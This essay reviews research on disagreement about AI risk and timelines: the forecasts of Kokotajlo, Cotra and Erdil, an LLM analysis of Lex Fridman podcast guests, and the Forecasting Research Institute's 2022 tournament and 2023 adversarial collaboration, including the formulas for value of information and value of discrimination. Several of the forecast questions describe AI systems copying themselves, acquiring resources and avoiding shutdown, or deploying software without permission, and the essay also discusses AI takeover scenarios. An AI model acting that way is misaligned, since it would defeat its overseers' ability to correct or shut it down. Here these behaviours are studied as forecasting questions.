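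Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil began by forecasting the same event, which helped a great deal. Each gave a median for when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036), and Erdil's was 40 (2063). In proportional terms the medians were about evenly spaced, each a little over three times the one before, although in years Erdil's was far from the other two.

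The participants traced the gap to several questions about how much is still missing from current systems. One was how well a model can learn a new job from the material in front of it, without further training. Another was how reliable systems are on long tasks, where errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A third question was whether clumsy AI systems that speed up AI research would quickly lead to broader and more capable ones. They also differed over how suspicious to be of an argument because its conclusion sounds crazy.

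A reviewer who later returned to *AI Timelines* thought most of these considerations were still relevant. The reviewer had started with slightly shorter timelines than Cotra's and had since moved about halfway toward Kokotajlo's, using a geometric mean. For the 2023 figures of 4 and 13 years, that mean is about 7 years.

Cotra has moved in the same direction. At the time of the dialogue, AI agents were just starting to manage tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as looking something up or making a phone call. She funded harder tests, in which agents had to carry out real-world tasks with many steps. She later wrote that progress seemed to be reaching practical use with a moderate rather than a huge lag, though she found the evidence noisy.

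Her later forecast gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% and 10% for the same dates. Her view probably changed less than this fivefold increase suggests, because the new forecast was for a much less demanding milestone.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved a little the other way. He led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By November 2025, he said that around 2030 was more likely. His and Cotra's forecasts ended up within a year or two of each other, at least if we ignore their differing definitions.

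The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a discussion in which Erdil still put transformative economic growth at least 30 to 35 years away, while his colleague Matthew Barnett said 10 to 15. They disagreed about whether acting independently over long periods is a much harder problem than the specialized reasoning that AI already does well. This is close to the question that had divided Erdil from Cotra and Kokotajlo in 2023. Of those three people's forecasts, two converged while Erdil's stayed far away, and the ones that moved seem to have done so more because of new AI systems than because of anything said in the dialogue.

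### Across the wider divide

All the participants in these conversations, except perhaps Hanson, took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, but many critics of the field don't. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Researchers who worked on the harms of AI attacked it for drawing attention away from damage AI was already doing, such as discrimination.

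In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examined the supposed conflict between AI ethics and AI alignment. They think one of its roots is a disagreement about probabilities. People on the alignment side expect that someone will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people on the ethics side consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to arguments about funding, urgency and good faith. The groups also differ in their priorities, as one is more concerned about the total number of people affected and the other about those who are already worst off.

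Bristow and colleagues also found a good deal of agreement between the two groups. Both want regulation, worry about competition between companies, and think that technology firms usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. However, the paper describes the groups from the outside, and the people in them didn't negotiate its wording.

Cotra had a more direct exchange in 2025 with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, published in the magazine *Asterisk* as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan expected the real world to limit the speed of progress, because AI systems would have to learn many jobs by doing them, in places where mistakes have serious consequences and organizations change slowly. Cotra was more worried that AI companies could make rapid progress internally, by using AI for their own research, before the public noticed. Both were interested in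 whether skills that AI learns in games or simulations would carry over to messy, open-ended work. If they did, much of the limit Narayanan expected would no longer apply.

Later that year, the two sides produced a joint statement. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay which argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, also in *Asterisk*, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* set out what they could all accept:

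- AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", but strong AGI that arrived in the near future would not be normal.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- AI will soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, though it may keep failing at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems.
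- Governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, and transparency, audits and reporting requirements would help.
- It is generally good for useful AI to spread through the economy.
- A secret, very rapid burst of AI self-improvement would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The first item comes close to a double crux by Sabien's standard, since both sides accept that strong AGI would be a radical break with the past if it arrived soon. They left open how likely that is, and whether automating AI research would lead to an explosion in capabilities or be held back by slower processes elsewhere. Their disagreement about how extraordinary the coming years will be therefore depends heavily on a forecast. The agreement on policy is narrower than it looks, since people who all favor audits can still disagree about whether to stop a training run.

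Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed their side of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organizations will determine how soon it changes society. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume superintelligence would follow, partly because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform and more work on helping society withstand shocks, which they consider the most neglected defense. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could support all of these measures and still think them far from enough.

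### Extracting disagreements from podcasts

All these exchanges needed willing participants. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to avoid that requirement by having language models search for disagreements between guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including guests who had never spoken to each other. They first released their paper, *Why They Disagree*, in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

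The analysis covered nearly all of the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarized what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then broke the reasoning into premises. A third model, from OpenAI, compared the results and made the final decision at each stage. The models sorted premises into facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument depended on.

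On extinction risk, this gave 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person, which left 9,182 pairs. They then used the models to check whether one speaker could hold both conclusions at once. In 82% of pairs, the answer was no. For those pairs, they used the models to find the specific premises that clashed and to identify which clashes would disappear if the two speakers settled another one. The clashes that would remain are the roots of the disagreement.

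Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy show how this works. The models found seven clashes between them, of which three were roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- If some AI systems go rogue, can well-behaved ones stop them before the damage is permanent?
- People have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that record tell us anything about a risk that allows no second chance?

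The other four clashes followed from the question about gradual improvement. For example, LeCun compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe by refining them over decades, while Yampolskiy compared permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. Arguing about which analogy is better would probably be a waste of time while they disagree about how gradually AI will improve.

To see which kinds of claims cause the most disagreement, the researchers compared each kind's share of the clashes with its share of all premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy used 23 premises between them, 12 of them about present or past facts, so about 52% of clashes would be factual if they occurred at random. Only two of the seven were (29%). Facts were also underrepresented in the extinction risk debate as a whole, making up 19.0% of the roots against an expected 38.6%, as were value judgments, at 11.1% against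 16.6%. Causal claims and forecasts accounted for the difference.

In arguments about AI and jobs, by contrast, forecasts alone accounted for almost half of the roots, since the speakers disagreed mainly about whether new work would replace the old as it had in the past. In arguments about AI companions, only about a quarter of the optimistic and pessimistic pairs contradicted each other at all. Those speakers often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

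The researchers also grouped the causal stories on each side of the extinction debate. Twelve speakers told the most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for people. Ten optimists saw no believable path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave animals, because people design it. The researchers sum this up as a dispute over whether AI is an artifact that its makers can understand and control, or a process that can surprise them.

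The thousands of pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from fewer than 200 conclusions and a single unusual argument can appear in dozens of comparisons. The researchers allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions. The excess of causal clashes remained, at 11.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 6.4 to 16.9. People who appear on one podcast are also an odd sample of those who disagree about AI.

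Two doctoral students checked the premises that the models extracted from 30 summaries. In the first round, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After the researchers improved the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. These results are reassuring about the extraction, but the main findings depend on whether the models correctly identified the clashes and their roots, which the students didn't check. LeCun and Yampolskiy haven't confirmed the analysis of their disagreement either. In a live conversation, one of them might have withdrawn a careless remark or given a better reason.

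The method also deals poorly with disagreements about what should count as evidence. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued on the podcast that claims about AI destroying humanity make no testable predictions and are closer to religion than to science. The models split this argument into premises about facts, definitions and values. But his disagreement with Yudkowsky, with whom the study pairs him, is largely about evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that their categories don't separate this from disagreements about AI itself.

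## The 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration

Andreessen's complaint that claims about AI risk are untestable also points to a practical problem for forecasting tournaments on the subject. Organizers normally reward whoever came closest to what happened, but they can't do that with a question about human extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes so slowly and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

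Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament anyway, under rules meant to get around these problems. The two sides failed to persuade each other, so in 2023 FRI ran a smaller project to find out why they disagreed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, the process had four stages, in which participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both while working in teams.

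FRI offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasion. For questions about dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest guesses scored best. On whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, for example, the ideal guesses were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. FRI also gave prizes for good written explanations, to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

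Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100. In the tournament, the high scorers were less worried than everyone else. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. This may not mean that better forecasters see less danger, since superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so a high score may partly measure how well someone knows that community.

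FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. The median forecasts on AI were as follows.

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
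| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely as the superforecasters did. The ratio was about 37 for extinction by 2050 and about 8 for extinction by 2100. Both groups thought the danger would grow, but the experts expected much more of it to come early.

The teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a workable way to kill everyone. Doubters said that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. The other side listed possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

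After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So if the two groups had agreed that AGI was coming, they would still have disagreed about what it would do. The ratio between their medians fell from about 9 to 6, but the gap grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5.

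The two groups agreed much more on how to allocate money and researchers. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was that, in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when asked how to spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they considered nuclear war the more likely catastrophe.

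### Four months of argument

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), likewise concludes that neither side materially moved the other. It also reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. That error would have lowered their scores under reciprocal scoring, whether or not they were right about AI.

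Several participants described the experience in the online discussion of the announcement. One had often changed their beliefs in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. This person's team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and a single forecast about pandemics had taken around 90 minutes. These complaints are about the format, so a better format might have worked.

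The experts were also an unusual group. Of those who started, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, while only 9% of the superforecasters had. The headline figure of 3% comes from 29 AI experts, so it shouldn't be read as the opinion of the whole field.

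Another reason to be cautious about the exact numbers is that answers can depend on whether a survey asks for odds or percentages. FRI also surveyed the general public and found that estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. An FRI employee guessed that the effect would be weaker among experts, who had mostly thought about the question already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could matter for a figure like 0.38%.

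Karger accepts that nobody really knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he compares the tournament to the long-running surveys of economists' inflation expectations. The superforecasters and experts might both be wrong about extinction, but someone who disagrees with them can say by how much, and researchers can see whether opinion changes.

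### How the forecasts had done by 2025

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the overall result as a draw. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

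Both groups had expected slower AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. Three of the rows cover tests for language models. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
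|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For each outcome, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Together, the four outcomes probably favored the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio closer to 3 or 4 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios. Multiplying would be valid only if the outcomes were independent, and they clearly aren't, because better language models would raise all four results together.

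The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI too, and there it made their forecasts more accurate.

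Neither group's record is especially impressive. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the forecasters beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

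FRI had hoped the check would also show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. Those questions include the price of hydrogen, so they aren't a very good test of anyone's judgment about AI. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are more relevant, and they are evidence against the view that the risk is low because progress will be slow. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters who were told to assume AGI by 2070 still gave only a 1% chance of extinction. Most of their disagreement with the worried experts would therefore remain even if they learned they had been wrong about speed.

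The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Setting up the 2023 collaboration

Some readers of the tournament results thought the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worry. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other subjects. Others thought the experts had spent too little time with people who disagreed with them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that after so much time on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and that he was unprepared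 to explain to them why he disagreed.

FRI tried to give both sides a fairer chance in its follow-up, which dealt only with AI, ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, and had 22 participants. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full account in March 2024.

The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. FRI chose people who had given good reasons for their forecasts and had worked well with others. Despite their low forecasts, many described themselves as concerned about the risks of advanced AI. One, whom FRI calls Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

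For the concerned group, FRI wanted eleven people who would probably put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject, including people from the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of them had good forecasting records.

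Before the discussions began, FRI asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that the funder's staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

Participants did most of their arguing on an online forum. Moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, which was the kind of contact one tournament participant had wanted. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes together, much as in Sabien's double crux, except that a moderator usually steered the conversation and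 asked follow-up questions. Eleven pairs could have held 44 calls over the four fortnights, and FRI's staff moderated about 35.

The participants and staff came up with around 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI reduced these in two steps:

1. Every two weeks, it picked about eleven promising ideas and turned them into questions. Participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. Over the project this produced 33 quick questions.
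2. It rewrote the best of these with stricter definitions and asked for about an hour's work on each. Only four questions got this far.

On the four long questions, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI could then calculate how much each answer should change a participant's mind, instead of taking their word that a question was a crux.

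Answering every question in the suggested time would have taken about nine and a half hours. Participants spent most of the project reading and arguing. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI noticed that the skeptics took longer over each question and were more reliable about meeting deadlines and answering email.

### How far the forecasts moved

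The table shows each group's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned side. The skeptics hardly moved as a group. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. Their median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried.

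In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. That looks like a modest success for the skeptics until one reads the reasons. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project started, and politicians and the public were beginning to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six said they were reacting to this:

- One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public opinion made it more likely that people would coordinate to slow or stop the development of more capable AI.
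- One went from 25% to 20%, because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.
- One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and now considered it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt rules that reduced the risk.

These three changes add up to 38 percentage points. The fall in the group's mean implies that all six together came down by about 51 points, so the three people who cited policy account for roughly three quarters of the movement. The median, which in a group of eleven is the sixth-highest forecast, also fell, from 25% to 20%, the same change that one of these three people made.

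Of the other three, one gave no reason. Another had thought more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared, which could well have come up in discussion. The last had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't count as one under FRI's definition, because humanity could lose control of its future to AI and still have a population above a million and a working economy. Someone who makes that change lowers their forecast of existential catastrophe without necessarily becoming less worried about AI.

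Changing the definition of the disaster doesn't remove the disagreement either. FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among the skeptics and 32% in the concerned group. The skeptics' figure was several times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, so some of their optimism came from thinking that a few people would survive or that society would recover.

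The groups were less separate than their medians suggest. At the end of the project, the most worried skeptic forecast 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group forecast 2.4%. Their forecasts were closer to each other than to most forecasts in their own groups. The highest forecast in the concerned group was more than 20 times the lowest.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, offers a rough way to judge whether this result is unusually poor. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. A larger share of participants in FRI's project, 15 of 22, changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error. The figures are hard to compare, though, because a scholar who reports a change of mind probably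 means more than moving from 21% to 18%, and because most of the scholars could run experiments together.

### What a study of 22 people can settle

The skeptics had more reading, more hours and three sessions with specialists, but their median moved by only 0.02 percentage points. This is fairly strong evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for these eleven people. They had also spent months in a tournament that paid people to persuade each other, which makes it harder to claim that they were ignorant of the arguments. But this also means that FRI had selected people who had already heard some of the arguments and stayed below 1%, and less stubborn superforecasters might have moved further.

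The project was a weaker test of the opposite explanation, that worried experts need more exposure to thoughtful skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no skeptical reading list or question sessions for the concerned group, whose median member spent less than half as much time on the project as the median skeptic. Most of the concerned group would therefore not have heard all of a skeptical case that took 80 hours to appreciate.

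The study also had no control group. FRI could have asked eleven other worried researchers for forecasts on April 1 and May 31 without including them in the discussions. If their median had also dropped from 25% to 20%, the obvious explanation would be news from those two months. The only evidence about what caused the changes is participants' own accounts, and people aren't always right about why they changed their minds. Someone who credits regulation might have started thinking about it because a skeptic brought it up.

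The forecasts also don't represent what experts in general believe. FRI picked people because they disagreed strongly, which guaranteed a large gap. The AI experts in the tournament gave a 12% chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and only 3% to extinction. The concerned group's 20% is for something much closer to extinction, and it comes from eleven people whom FRI chose because it expected them to be worried.

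Open Philanthropy's role deserves some suspicion. It paid for the project, and its staff suggested participants, recommended reading for the skeptics and supplied one of the specialists. Karnofsky also commented on a draft of the report. This would tend to favor the worried side, but the skeptics didn't change their minds, so it more likely affected which worried people took part. Researchers known to one funder may share a particular view of how AI could go wrong, and others who are just as worried for different reasons may have been missing.

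The forecasts also reached far beyond anything in the participants' track records, to the end of the century, 77 years away. In one large set of superforecasting questions, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and others have found that experts can beat simple historical averages on some kinds of political questions as far as 25 years ahead, though much less accurately than two years ahead. Participants acknowledged this limitation, and Stella, a member of the concerned group, called her number a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate".

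A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton faculty page. Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela were added as authors, and Hadshar is no longer listed. The title's emphasis also changed, from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* for the 2024 report to *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* for the article, with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

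FRI gave all the participants false names. This probably made it easier for them to admit ignorance, as when a skeptic called Blake wrote that he was "operating completely outside of my area of expertise" on the price of computing power. It also means that outsiders can't find out whether participants such as Gus and Stella have changed their minds in the last three years, whereas readers of the 2021 dialogues can look up what Yudkowsky and Christiano have said since.

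## How the 2023 study measured a crux, and which questions scored

In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for future events, nearly all of them by 2030, that might reduce the disagreement. They used the participants' conditional forecasts to calculate two scores for the question about each event. *Value of information* (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief about the *ultimate question*, which here is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much the answer should shrink or widen the disagreement between two people.

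An event that would alarm someone can still make a poor crux if they are almost sure it won't happen, because they will probably learn nothing new. Both scores therefore weight each possible change of mind by its probability.

### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate VOI with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She gives a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance to AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If AI does this, her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28%. If AI doesn't do it, she should drop to 15.7%, so that the two branches average out to 20%:

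(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

To turn this into a score, the researchers borrowed a common way of grading forecasts, the log score. It is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose AI does copy itself and Alice moves from 20% to 28%. If a catastrophe follows, she scores log(0.28/0.20), or 0.14613, better than if she had stayed at 20%. If no catastrophe follows, she scores 0.04576 worse, because she gave 72% to what happened when she could have given 80%. She now considers the first outcome 28% likely, so she expects a net gain of

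0.28 × 0.14613 − 0.72 × 0.04576 = 0.00797

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one. For a forecast that moves from q to p, the general formula is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with logarithms to base 10. VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. If U is the catastrophe, C is the event in the crux question, and P(U | C) is the probability of U given C, then

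VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

The divergence for Alice's other branch, from 20% down to 15.7%, is 0.00267. Her VOI is therefore

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compared it with the score of a perfect question, whose answer would make Alice certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone at 20%, a perfect question scores 0.217. Alice's question scores 2.08% of that, which is about as good as the concerned group's best questions.

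The maximum depends on how sure someone already is. It is about 0.24 for a person at 25% but only 0.0034 for a person at 0.1%, who has much less uncertainty to remove, so the two groups' raw scores are hard to compare. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. Yet the raw divergence is 0.00017 for the first move and 0.0015 for the second, almost nine times as large. The first move scores higher only as a share of the forecaster's maximum, at 4.9% compared with 0.8%. The percentages are therefore a better guide to the skeptics' views than the raw scores.

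### Value of discrimination

To calculate VOD, the researchers first needed a measure of how much two people disagree. They asked how much each person's expected log score would improve by switching to the other's forecast, supposing the other was right, and added the two improvements together. For forecasts a and b, this simplifies to

disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known. A question with a positive VOD is a *convergent crux*, because its answer should bring the two people closer together. A question with a negative VOD is a *divergent crux*.

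The report's main example involves a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael. The question is whether evaluators will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". The evaluators could be ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a project with similar aims.

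| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast | Gap in points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |

A yes would push them further apart, while a no would bring them closer together. To find out what to expect on average, we need one probability for a yes, but Blake gives 15% and Yael gives 31.5%. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement is then

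0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010 = 0.4664

This is 5.35% lower than the present score. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and report that Blake and Yael should end up 21.48 points apart. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives a slightly different figure:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7

The two calculations differ because the study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converts the result back into points. By either calculation, the answer should narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by only about one point.

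Blake and Yael can expect to converge only because they disagree about how likely a yes is. Each person's future forecast, averaged using that person's own probabilities, equals their present one. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, the gap between their forecasts couldn't shrink on average, whether measured in points or on the logarithmic scale. A double crux likewise needs two people who disagree about the claim itself.

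The report illustrates a nearly perfect convergent crux with two hypothetical forecasters, one who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives the transformation a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether the transformation happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. In the real study, no question removed as much as 6% for the median pair.

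### The strongest convergent crux

Pairing each of the eleven skeptics with each of the eleven concerned participants gave 121 possible pairs. The question about evaluators was the best convergent crux resolving by 2030 for 49 of these pairs. Participants had forecast it twice, in a ten-minute version and an hour-long one, and the total combines 16 pairs from the first with 33 from the second. The runner-up, which was best for only seven pairs, was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software better than itself at writing AI software and deploy it without permission.

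Most of the expected convergence comes from the question resolving no. The median skeptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave a yes a 25% chance, and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 22.8% after a no, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The question is therefore much more likely to reduce the disagreement by slightly reassuring the concerned side than by alarming the skeptics.

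People on the concerned side also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Xander would add 10 percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would be slightly less worried, because it would show that people were running tests good enough to catch the problem. Riley thought a better policy response and a shorter time to prepare might cancel each other out. Among the skeptics, James doubted that a yes would be a step toward disaster, because the models might barely have the abilities, the question didn't require them to harm anyone, and people would probably respond by working harder on safety.

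The skeptics would learn much more from this question if the concerned group is right about how likely a yes is. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the skeptics' own changes of mind but the concerned group's probabilities, the median score became about 120 times as large, and the question rose from eighth place to second. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such a difference is an opportunity for a bet, in which one side wagers that the other will be more surprised than it expects.

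### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was about the views of people it already trusted. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers would say that their probability of an AI catastrophe had halved. The five were Neel Nanda and four people from the 2021 dialogues: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more.

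The table shows median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the two branches in a row won't average exactly to the group's starting forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
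| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
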